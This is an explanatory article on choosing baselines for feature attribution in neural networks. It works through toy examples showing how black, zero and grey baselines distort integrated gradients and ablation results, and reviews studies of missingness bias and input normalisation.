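# Choosing a baseline for feature attribution: zero input and zero activation as representations of absence

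## What is feature attribution, and why does it need a baseline?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a neural network by dividing it among the features that went into it. Each feature gets a number, which is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. For an image, the features are usually pixels, so the result is a map of which parts of the image mattered to the output. For text, the features are words or pieces of words.

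Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, ran one such method on a network that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The large attributions fell on a few pixels that looked like lesions. They were positive around the edges and negative in the middle, which suggests that the network was responding to the boundary of each lesion. A map like this gives a doctor some grounds for trusting or doubting a grade. Attributions can also expose bugs. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, they noticed that several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, and traced this to a gap in the network's design.

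An attribution covers only one prediction, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it doesn't show how features interact or what logic the network follows. Even within those limits, methods often disagree about the same prediction. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see. One of these, which they phrase as "Compared to what?", is the choice of reference point.

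### Compared with what?

A toy model in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows why the question matters. The model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If the person puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the model predicts 115,000. The first investment contributes 105,000 compared with investing nothing in it, but only 10,500 compared with investing 90,000 in it, and both answers are correct for the same model.

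The multipliers, 1.05 and 10, show how much one more unit of money would add. By that measure, the second investment looks almost ten times as important as the first, although it accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Ancona and colleagues call such scores "local" and use "global" for scores that measure a feature's effect against a baseline.

A baseline is the state that the real input is compared with. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly imagine what would have happened without it. For a network, the baseline is a second input, usually written x′, that has the same size as the real input x and in which the features are supposed to be absent. It isn't obvious what absence means for a pixel. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects the idea to social science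 research, which finds that people explain things by contrast. The practical lesson of *The Explanation Game* (2019) is that whoever wants the explanation should choose the baseline deliberately and not treat it as a detail of the software. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it lets a reader see which comparison the attributions are based on.

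### Weights, activations and the ReLU

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a large set of examples.

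The fixed function has to bend somewhere, because a chain of purely linear steps would collapse into one linear formula. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A rectifier unit passes a positive sum through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011), which showed that deep networks of these units train well, describes the zero output as "no response". About half of the hidden units in the paper's networks output exactly zero after random initialisation. For a given input, the units that are on behave linearly, so the network's nonlinearity comes entirely from units switching on or off.

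### Saturation

An obvious way to score a feature is by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one nudges that feature. The software that trains networks computes gradients anyway, so this is cheap. But it can fail badly, and Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. At 0 the ReLU outputs 1, so f is 0. At 2 the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so f is 1. But f is flat beyond x = 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0, and a method that uses only that gradient attributes none of the increase in f to the input.

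This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs in large networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, for a series of images that run from the baseline to a real photograph. The score for the correct class rises early in the series and then barely changes. At the full photograph, small changes to the pixels have little effect on the score, even though the prediction depends on those pixels.

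### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to get round saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i the attribution

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the network's output. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line between baseline and input: the baseline itself when α is 0, the real input when α is 1, and an even blend of the two when α is 0.5. The fraction ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i at that point, and the integral averages it over the whole line. The factor in front, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), is the distance that feature i travels. Average slope times distance gives a change in output, just as average speed times time gives a distance.

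For the function above, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input's attribution is now 1, which equals the entire rise.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum. It computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line, averages the gradients, and multiplies by the distance. With m = 5 in the example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

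One can tell whether m is large enough because the exact attributions have to add up. This property is called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Each attribution is the part of the change in F that comes from one feature's movement. By the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus, these parts sum to F(x) − F(x′). We can therefore check the approximation by comparing the sum of the attributions with this difference, and increase m if the gap is large. In the five-point calculation the total is 0.8 instead of 1, a clear sign that five points are too few.

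Completeness is useful for checking the arithmetic but not the choice of baseline, because it holds for every baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a function that multiplies two features, F = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives each feature ½ with the baseline (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1 with the baseline (1, 0). Both sets of scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but a user would draw quite different conclusions from them about the first feature.

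Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total among the features, even after the baseline is chosen. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, averages their effects over the possible orders, and gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, admit that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

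They argued that only methods that add up gradients along some path satisfy a short list of axioms, including completeness. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that this claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem from work on cost sharing, where more demand never lowers the total cost, but increasing a network's input can lower its output. Lundstrom and colleagues recovered a version of the result by adding another axiom. That result concerns the choice of path, so the user still has to supply the baseline.

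Current work has not settled which baseline to use. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of networks that detect depression from electrical recordings of the brain, applied integrated gradients with 100 steps, using both an all-zero baseline and a baseline of random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data. The stated reason for using both was that the explanations might depend on the choice of baseline.

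Ablation is a simpler method that does not use gradients. It replaces a feature's value, or a hidden unit's activation, with a fixed or sampled value, runs the network again, and takes the change in output as the score. The replacement value is the baseline. Ancona and colleagues ablate input features one at a time, replacing each with zero.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient at the actual input, so for the saturating function above it gives 2 × 0 = 0. Sarpong and Commey point out that this method amounts to integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step.

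### A network small enough to check by hand

Much of the argument about baselines is easier to follow with numbers, and two pixels and two hidden units are enough. Let x₁ be the brightness of a pixel on some object and x₂ the brightness of a pixel in the background behind it, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network is

h = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.2)

g = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2)

F = 2h − g

The unit h has a weight of +1 on the background, a weight of −1 on the object and a bias of −0.2, so it is active only when the background is brighter than the object by more than 0.2. The unit g has the same bias but the two weights swapped, so it is active only when the object is brighter than the background by more than 0.2. The output F = 2h − g is a score for "dark object on a bright background". I chose these weights to keep the arithmetic easy, and they don't come from a trained model.

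For a black object on a white background, x = (0, 1). The sum inside h is 1 − 0 − 0.2, so h = 0.8. The sum inside g is 0 − 1 − 0.2 = −1.2, so the ReLU gives g = 0. The output is F = 2 × 0.8 − 0 = 1.6.

The two zeros in this calculation mean different things. The input x₁ = 0 records that the object is black, and it is zero only because this encoding uses 0 for black. The activation g = 0 means that the weighted sum plus bias was not positive, so g adds nothing to the output for this picture.

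Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attribution to input features from attribution to internal components such as neurons, and observe that researchers use perturbations and gradients for both. The two are easy to confuse because the methods look the same, and a researcher can write "baseline = 0" in either case. For the pixels in this example, that means comparing the picture with an all-black one, while for the hidden units it means comparing their activations with a state in which both h and g output zero.

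## What is a baseline meant to represent?

Whether zero is a good baseline depends on what a baseline is for, and researchers have not agreed on that. Nearly all of them use the word "absence", but they mean different things by it, and a baseline can fit one meaning without fitting the others. Some want the network's output to be neutral at the baseline, while others want an input that contains no signal. A third idea comes from game theory, where a player can stay out of the game. Researchers in medical imaging have asked for a realistic input that lacks only the evidence in question, and some recent work argues that the choice should depend on the user's question.

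### A neutral output

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that most networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral. They advise developers to check that the score there is close to zero, because if F(x′) is about zero, completeness makes the attributions add up to the prediction, and a reader can treat each one as a share of the prediction without thinking about the baseline. If the network scores the input at 0.9 and the baseline at 0.4, the attributions add up to only 0.5.

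Zero is not always a neutral prediction, for example when a model predicts house prices. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) defines the neutral prediction as the one a model would make without any information about the case. For a numerical prediction this is the average outcome, and for a classifier it is the overall frequency of each class. If 3% of patients have a disease, the neutral prediction for that disease is 3%.

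In a nonlinear model, the average input usually doesn't produce the average prediction. Hentschel's example is f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. At the average input, (0, 0), f is 1, but the average of f over the data is 2 because the squared term adds the variance of x₁. Attributions computed from the average input therefore add up to f(x) − 1, whereas the neutral comparison, against the average prediction, would be f(x) − 2.

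Requiring neutrality also leaves too many candidate baselines. In the two-pixel network introduced earlier, F = 0 whenever the two pixels differ by 0.2 or less. The black object on a white background, x = (0, 1), has F = 1.6. One neutral baseline is (0.8, 1), a light grey object on a white background. Only the object's pixel changes between this baseline and x, so integrated gradients attributes all 1.6 to the object. Another is (0, 0.2), a black object on a nearly black background. Only the background pixel changes between this baseline and x, so the background gets all 1.6.

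Both baselines pass the near-zero check, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which pixel mattered. Both also contain a faint dark object on a brighter background, which is the pattern that F scores.

Hentschel uses many neutral inputs instead of one. The inputs with a neutral prediction form a curve or surface in the space of all inputs, and his method averages integrated gradients over real data points on or near it. *FRInGe* (2026) also starts from the output, defining the reference point in the space of predictions so that nobody has to pick a reference input by rule of thumb.

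### No signal in the input

Sundararajan and colleagues knew that a near-zero score was not enough to make an image a good baseline. Their counterexample is an adversarial image, one with tiny changes designed to alter the network's output. For instance, someone can alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. The image still shows a microscope, so if it serves as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, some of the attributions will reflect the microscope. In a network with a thousand classes, the image hardly needs to be adversarial, because almost any photograph without an elephant will have a low probability for "elephant".

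They therefore add a second requirement, that the baseline convey "a complete absence of signal", so that whatever appears in the attributions comes from the input. They propose a black image for object recognition and note that a noise image has the same property. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) likewise justifies its new baseline as consistent with the "uninformative" property.

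It is less clear by whose standard a baseline should be uninformative. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the black image partly on the grounds that humans would see it as an absence of signal. For text networks, they recommend replacing each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, so a person can't inspect it to judge whether it is empty. They justify it instead by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes a vector of length zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. The first argument relies on human perception and the second on the network's parameters, so a baseline may be uninformative by one standard but not the other.

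### A player who stays out of the game

Integrated gradients is based on cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group earns among its members. Suppose three people run a market stall. We can find out what the third person adds by comparing the takings when all three work with the takings when she stays at home. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that missingness is well defined in this setting, because a participant is either in or out of a coalition (a set of participants), and the game has a value in both cases.

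A neural network needs a number in every input slot. As Ancona and colleagues explain in an appendix, current architectures don't allow a feature to be removed without retraining, and retraining would produce a different network from the one that made the prediction. The usual substitute is a placeholder value. But the placeholder has to come from the same space as real inputs, so a real feature may have the same value, in which case the network processes the real feature and the placeholder identically.

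Zero is the usual placeholder, and Ancona and colleagues offer one justification for it. If a network has no biases and every activation function maps 0 to 0, an all-zero input produces an output of zero. In practice, networks with biases often produce an output close to zero as well. Ancona and colleagues conclude that zero is "reasonable, although arbitrary". Their justification addresses only whether the output is neutral, and doesn't distinguish a zero that means "missing" from a measured zero.

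Instead of using a single placeholder, we can average the output over the values that the missing feature might have had. This requires choosing a distribution, and Sarpong and Commey distinguish several options that give different results when features are correlated. For example, take the product F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), and suppose that in the data both features are 0 in half of the cases and both are 1 in the other half. The output when x₂ is missing then depends on which distribution we use.

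- With a placeholder of 0, the output is 0.
- If we draw x₂ from its overall distribution, it is 1 half of the time, and the average output is 0.5.
- If we draw x₂ only from cases in which x₁ = 1, it is always 1, and so is the output.

Removing x₂ lowers the output by 1, by 0.5 or not at all, depending on the calculation. The first two calculations run the network on the input (1, 0), which never occurs in these data. The third avoids this, but in a model with many features it requires estimating how each feature depends on all the others.

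### A blood sugar reading of zero

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the placeholder problem with a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature and has correctly learned that very low levels are dangerous. A blood sugar reading of zero would be fatal, but integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline would give that feature an attribution of zero, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0 − 0.

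A simplified risk score, meant as an illustration and not a clinical formula, shows that the problem extends beyond that one reading. Let s be blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre, and let the risk be ReLU(1 − s/70), which falls linearly from 1 at a reading of zero to 0 at a reading of 70. Because s is the only feature, by completeness its attribution is the risk at the reading minus the risk at the baseline. A normal fasting reading is around 90.

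| Reading | Risk | Attribution with baseline 0 | Attribution with baseline 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 35 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 90 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The result for 35 is arguably worse than the result for 0. A reading of 35 is dangerously low, but against the zero baseline it counts as lowering the patient's risk, because 35 is safer than 0. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares the patient with one who could not be alive. In a model with more features, a blood sugar reading of 0 would still receive zero attribution, and the whole difference in output would be attributed to the other features.

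Giving zero attribution to a feature at its baseline value is deliberate. Sarpong and Commey list this among the axioms of attribution as "missingness": if xᵢ = x′ᵢ, then feature i gets an attribution of 0. This is sensible if the baseline value means that the feature is absent, since an absent feature shouldn't get credit, but the axiom doesn't establish whether the baseline value means that.

### A realistic input without the evidence

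In some diseases, the evidence is the absence of a signal. Oesophageal manometry records pressure along the gullet, and one sign of disease is that the normal waves of pressure are missing. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, note that low values encode the disease in such recordings, so an all-zero baseline can match them by accident. Those values then receive no attribution, although they should receive the most.

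They propose two definitions. A baseline x′ satisfies basic missingness for a class y if

C_y(x′) ≈ 0

where C_y is the classifier's output for that class. This is the neutrality requirement under another name. The baseline satisfies semantic missingness if three conditions hold:

1. C_y(x′) ≈ 0
2. x′ ∈ M
3. ‖x′ − x‖₂ is small

M is the data manifold, roughly the set of inputs that could plausibly occur. The expression in the third condition is the straight-line distance between the baseline and the input. Together, the conditions describe a counterfactual, such as the same patient's scan as it might look without the disease.

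The blood sugar baseline fails the basic definition because the risk at zero is high. The microscope picture passes it, so basic missingness can't be sufficient. The semantic definition is harder to satisfy, but an adversarial image can come close. Suppose someone starts from the diseased scan and makes tiny changes until the disease score disappears. The altered scan meets the first and third conditions, so it satisfies the definition if it belongs to M. Nobody has a formula for M, and a scan with imperceptible changes looks realistic. Geiger and colleagues measured the realism of their generated scans to rule out adversarial artefacts.

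The first condition is also ambiguous because C can be either a probability or a logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. In a yes-or-no classifier, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. A scan classified as healthy with high confidence has a probability near 0 and a strongly negative logit, so it meets the condition if C is a probability but not if C is a logit. By Hentschel's standard, a prediction of 0% or 50% is neutral only if it equals the base rate of the disease.

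Semantic missingness also conflicts with the requirement that a baseline carry no signal. A healthy version of a patient's scan contains everything in the original, such as ribs and organs, except the disease. Geiger and colleagues want this, because features that are the same in both scans then receive no attribution. They prove that if a perfect counterfactual differs from the input only in the diseased pixels, and its prediction is neutral, integrated gradients gives exactly zero attribution to every other pixel. The proof uses the same factor, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), that hid the fatal blood sugar reading. For imperfect counterfactuals, they prove only an upper limit on the error. That limit shrinks as the baseline approaches the perfect one, but the error in a particular case may not.

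On the manometry recordings, a zero baseline placed 85% of the attribution outside the region marked as diseased, compared with 72% for the best generated counterfactual. The counterfactual agrees better with the annotations, but the classifier may use other parts of the recording. In one of the paper's checks, the zero-baseline attributions outside the marked region were set to zero, and pixels were then replaced in the resulting order of importance. If the classifier relied on the marked region, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it didn't in any of the three datasets. The check could not determine whether the classifier was using information elsewhere or whether the altered images were too unlike its training data.

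### The comparison that the user has in mind

Hentschel argues that we should begin with the question the explanation has to answer. His "canonical" question is why the model predicts this value rather than the neutral one, so the reference is neutral inputs. Other questions call for different references. If a rejected loan applicant asks why the bank did not accept her, the natural reference is the set of accepted applications. If parents ask why a model predicts that their newborn daughter will be unusually tall for a woman, the reference is other girls. Sex is then the same in the input and in every baseline, so it gets an attribution of zero. If the reference were newborns of both sexes, sex could get a substantial attribution.

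*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) makes a related distinction between "pointwise" explanations, which give the evidence for a prediction, and "contrastive" ones, which explain why the model chose class A over class B. It classes integrated gradients as pointwise, which fits when the baseline's score is near zero and the reader can ignore it. With accepted loans or healthy scans as the baseline, the same formula gives a contrastive explanation.

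If the question determines the baseline, one prediction can have several correct attributions. Sarpong and Commey call this "disagreement without error". Hentschel's function (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ shows how far the results from two reasonable references can differ. Averaged over many cases, the attribution is 0 for both features when all data points serve as baselines, but +0.44 for x₁ and −0.44 for x₂ when only neutral points do. The total is zero either way, and more data doesn't make the two results converge. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reaches a similar conclusion about whole families of methods. It tests a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system fully specified by three equations, so the paper could compute reference explanations directly from the physics. It found that the families answer distinct questions instead of approximating one true explanation.

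Because several answers can be correct, whoever produces the explanation has some freedom to choose a convenient comparison. Hentschel presents his canonical question as a way to remove much of that freedom, but a user who wants to know something else has no reason to accept his question. Even a precise question can leave a choice of comparison. The rejected applicant could compare herself with all accepted applicants or with the accepted applicant most similar to her, and the two comparisons may single out different features.

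### Four tests

These requirements reduce to four questions that we can ask about any baseline, whether it is an input or a state of the hidden units:

1. Is the state neutral? The output should be near zero, or near what the model would predict without information about the case.
2. Is it uninformative? The state should not contain a pattern of its own that could show up in the attributions.
3. Does it occur in ordinary use? If it doesn't, the model's response to it may be an accident of training.
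4. Can we tell it apart from a real value? If we can't, a feature that has this value for a real reason will look absent.

The third and fourth tests conflict. The classifier regularly receives healthy scans, but for the same reason their pixel values are real values, not missing ones. The all-zero word embedding is easy to tell apart from any word, but the network never received it in training. An input can pass both tests if the training data included an explicit marker for missing values, but most image classifiers are trained without one.

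## Why does a black image fail to represent the absence of content?

A black image represents an absence of light, which is an absence of content only in some kinds of image. An image classifier responds to patterns of light and dark, and the dark parts of a pattern can matter as much as the bright ones.

### The case for black

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline for both of their image networks, one that grades retinal photographs and one that recognises everyday objects. They argued that a black image contains no objects, scores near zero and is a valid input that looks empty to a person.

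They preferred black to random noise because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. That affects how the attribution map looks but has no bearing on whether black represents absence.

### Black pixels get no attribution

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which gave the fatal blood sugar reading no attribution, has the same effect on images. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of 0, regardless of how it affects the network's output.

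The two-pixel network is an example of what this can hide. Its score for "dark object on a bright background" is F = 2h − g, which equals 1.6 for a black object on a white background, x = (0, 1).

With a black baseline, (0, 0), only the background pixel changes. As its brightness rises from 0 to 1, h stays off until the brightness reaches 0.2. The slope of F is therefore 0 over the first fifth of the line and 2 over the rest, which averages 1.6. The background changes by 1, so its attribution is 1.6, and the object's is 0.

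With a white baseline, (1, 1), only the object's brightness changes, from 1 to 0. F falls as the object gets brighter, with an average slope of −1.6. Multiplying that slope by the change of −1 gives the object an attribution of 1.6, and the background gets 0.

With a mid-grey baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the object darkens by 0.5 and the background brightens by 0.5. The difference between them still grows steadily from 0 to 1, so the average slopes are again −1.6 and 1.6. Each pixel changes by half as much as before, so its attribution is 0.8.

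The same calculation works for a uniform grey of any brightness c. The object gets 1.6c and the background gets 1.6(1 − c).

| Baseline | F at the baseline | Object (black) | Background (white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Very dark grey, c = 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Mid-grey, c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| White, c = 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

F is 0 at all of these baselines, so checking for a neutral score can't help us choose among them. The network uses both pixels, since turning the object white or the background black lowers F from 1.6 to 0.

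*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the effect in a real photograph of a killer whale. Inception V4 recognises the whale correctly, but the attribution map leaves out its black parts. With a black baseline, those pixels would have received zero attribution from any network, so the map doesn't support the conclusion that this network relied on the white patches.

Other colours have the same problem. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that a constant baseline of any colour makes that colour unimportant by definition. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, conclude that a uniform colour is suitable only if the important pixels don't contain it. That condition is hard to apply, since the purpose of attribution is to find the important pixels.

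Attributions can be even worse for pixels that are dark but not completely black. Suppose the object in the two-pixel picture is very dark grey, so that x = (0.1, 1) and F = 1.4. With a black baseline, the background gets about 1.56 and the object about −0.16. The object's darkness helps to produce the score, but the attribution counts the object as evidence against "dark object on a bright background". This happens because the object is compared with an even darker one, just as comparison with a blood sugar of zero made a dangerously low reading look reassuring.

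The negative centre and positive surround in the retinal maps could be a response to the boundary of each lesion. But if a lesion is darker than the tissue around it, a network that simply compares their brightness could also produce this pattern against a black baseline. Repeating the calculation with a bright baseline would help to separate the two explanations, because the centre should turn positive if the network is comparing brightness.

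### Darkness as evidence

For some classes, darkness is a reason to predict the class. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to sort photographs of skin lesions into melanoma and two benign conditions. They rejected a black baseline because black is strongly associated with melanoma. The pixels of a dark lesion would be close to the baseline, so the lesion would get almost no attribution. They argued this from the formula and used noise baselines in their experiments, so they didn't measure how much a black baseline would have reduced the lesion's attribution.

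A black baseline might not be neutral. If a network has learned to associate black with melanoma, it could give an entirely black image a high melanoma score. The attributions for a real melanoma would then add up to a very small or negative number.

The number of classes also matters. A near-zero score is easy to get in a network with a thousand classes, but with three classes whose probabilities add up to 1, at least one must have a probability of a third or more, so no image can have a near-zero probability for every class.

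Suppose a model's score for "night scene" is 1 minus the average brightness of two pixels, so black is the strongest possible evidence. A dim picture, (0.1, 0.3), scores 0.8, while the black baseline scores 1. Integrated gradients gives the pixels −0.05 and −0.15, so both count against "night scene" even though the model confidently classifies the picture as one, because the baseline contains more evidence for "night scene" than the picture does.

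Margeloiu and colleagues note that black is a common baseline for retinal photographs, and they don't object to it there. Whether black is acceptable depends on what dark pixels mean in the images the network classifies, so its use in one field doesn't justify using it in another.

### Dim images and black patches

A black baseline may also be an input that does not occur in ordinary use. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) call a black image a statistical outlier for most pretrained networks and question whether an explanation relative to such an implausible point is relevant.

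With a black baseline, the images on the line between the baseline and the input are all darkened copies of the photograph. The copy at α = 0.1 has a tenth of the original brightness. In the Inception V4 example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the largest gradients occur at small values of α. Much of the attribution therefore comes from the network's response to very dim images, which may be rare in its training data.

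Yang and colleagues use a simple function to show how much the early part of the line can affect the attributions. The function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At the input (1.5, 1.5), it is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. But two thirds of the line from (0, 0) lies in the region where x₂ matters more, so integrated gradients gives 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂, which Yang and colleagues consider misleading. One could reply that integrated gradients is meant to explain the whole change from zero, not the slope at the input. That reply is persuasive when the points near zero are meaningful, but less so when they are images that the network has hardly ever received.

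Ablation has a related problem. It usually blacks out only part of an image, which creates a black shape with sharp edges that the network may respond to. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named the resulting distortion "missingness bias" and measured it on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers.

Jain and colleagues compared two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a value at every position. To remove a region, the researchers had to paint it black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could delete a patch's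 token and run the network on the others. This is much closer to the game-theoretic idea of an absent player.

They removed patches step by step in random order, most salient first, and least salient first. ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions under all three orders. If black patches were a good stand-in for absence, removing unimportant regions should have made little difference at first. With half of the image blacked out at random, the model's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, the last of which looks rather like a grid of black squares.

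Jain and colleagues also measured how close in meaning each changed prediction was to the original. By the time they had blacked out 25% of the image, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely irrelevant to the picture. When they dropped tokens from ViT-S instead, it kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. ViT-S's predictions also stayed spread fairly evenly across the classes.

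The contrast could come from the networks' design or from how Jain and colleagues removed the patches, since both differed. To separate the two, they also painted patches black for ViT-S. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, but more than when they dropped the tokens. Part of the advantage thus comes from the transformer itself and part from being able to leave a patch out.

Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel biased ResNet-50 in much the same way as black did. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, though a blurred patch still reveals some of its content. The experiment is strong evidence against treating a black patch as empty, but weaker evidence against an entirely black baseline, because integrated gradients dims the whole image evenly and never covers only part of it.

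For methods that do cover parts of an image, the fill colour can strongly affect the explanation. LIME, a widely used example, covers regions of the image at random, records how the output changes, and fits a linear formula that gives each region a weight. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the highest-weighted regions. For ResNet-50, the results for different colours agreed hardly more than randomly generated explanations did.

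They then tested whether LIME's top regions were important to the network by removing them. On ResNet-50, where regions were removed by blacking them out, removing the ones LIME had picked for that network changed predictions about as quickly as removing random ones. The black patches did so much damage themselves that they hid any effect of what they covered. On ViT-S, where the regions' tokens were dropped instead, removing the regions LIME had picked for that network changed predictions clearly faster than removing random ones.

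Training can reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, it handled missing patches much better, and LIME's explanations became distinguishable from random ones. But an explanation of the retrained network may not hold for the original. Retraining made little difference to ViT-S, which suggests that it could already handle missing patches.

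Later tests support the main finding but show that the remedies have limits. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested "layer masking", which applies the mask within the network's layers as well as to the image. ResNet-50 was much more robust with this method than with black or grey patches, but still less robust than vision transformers. The shape of the mask could also influence the prediction, which matters when a cut-out has the outline of the object it is supposed to remove. According to the paper, training on masked images is only a partial solution.

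In medical images, the bias can have a consistent direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that masking unimportant regions can push predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour remains visible. An ablation study would then attribute the tumour diagnosis partly to harmless tissue, because covering that tissue lowers the tumour score. The paper proposes correcting the output probabilities afterwards, which works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

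### Zero depends on the encoding

So far, zero has meant black because the example encodes black as 0 and white as 1. Nothing about a picture requires this. We could record darkness instead of brightness by setting z = 1 − x, so that black is 1 and white is 0. The two hidden units become

h = ReLU(z₁ − z₂ − 0.2)

g = ReLU(z₂ − z₁ − 0.2)

and F is still 2h − g. The black object on a white background is now z = (1, 0), and its score is still 1.6. Every picture gets the same score as before.

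But the zero vector, z = (0, 0), is now a white image. Integrated gradients with "baseline = 0" gives the object 1.6 and the background 0. With the original encoding of brightness, the same baseline setting gave the object 0 and the background 1.6, even though the picture and the network's behaviour were the same.

This matters in practice because most image software rescales pixels before they reach the network. The usual ImageNet normalisation takes brightness values between 0 and 1, subtracts an average for each colour channel, and divides by that channel's standard deviation. The averages for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. For a black pixel, the red value becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229, or about −2.12. All three channels together give

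black = (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80)

After this normalisation, an input of all zeros represents a uniform image in the average colour, a slightly brownish grey. Someone who passes it to the software as the "black baseline" is therefore using a grey one. Black pixels will then have large factors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), while pixels close to the average colour will receive almost no attribution.

Published descriptions don't always distinguish a black image from an all-zero input. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, integrated gradients uses the all-zero vector by default. Goh and colleagues describe their baseline as "zero (black image)" in experiments with normalised inputs, but setting the pixels to zero gives a black image only if it is done before normalising. Anyone who wants to reproduce such a result needs to know whether the pixels were set to zero before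 or after normalisation.

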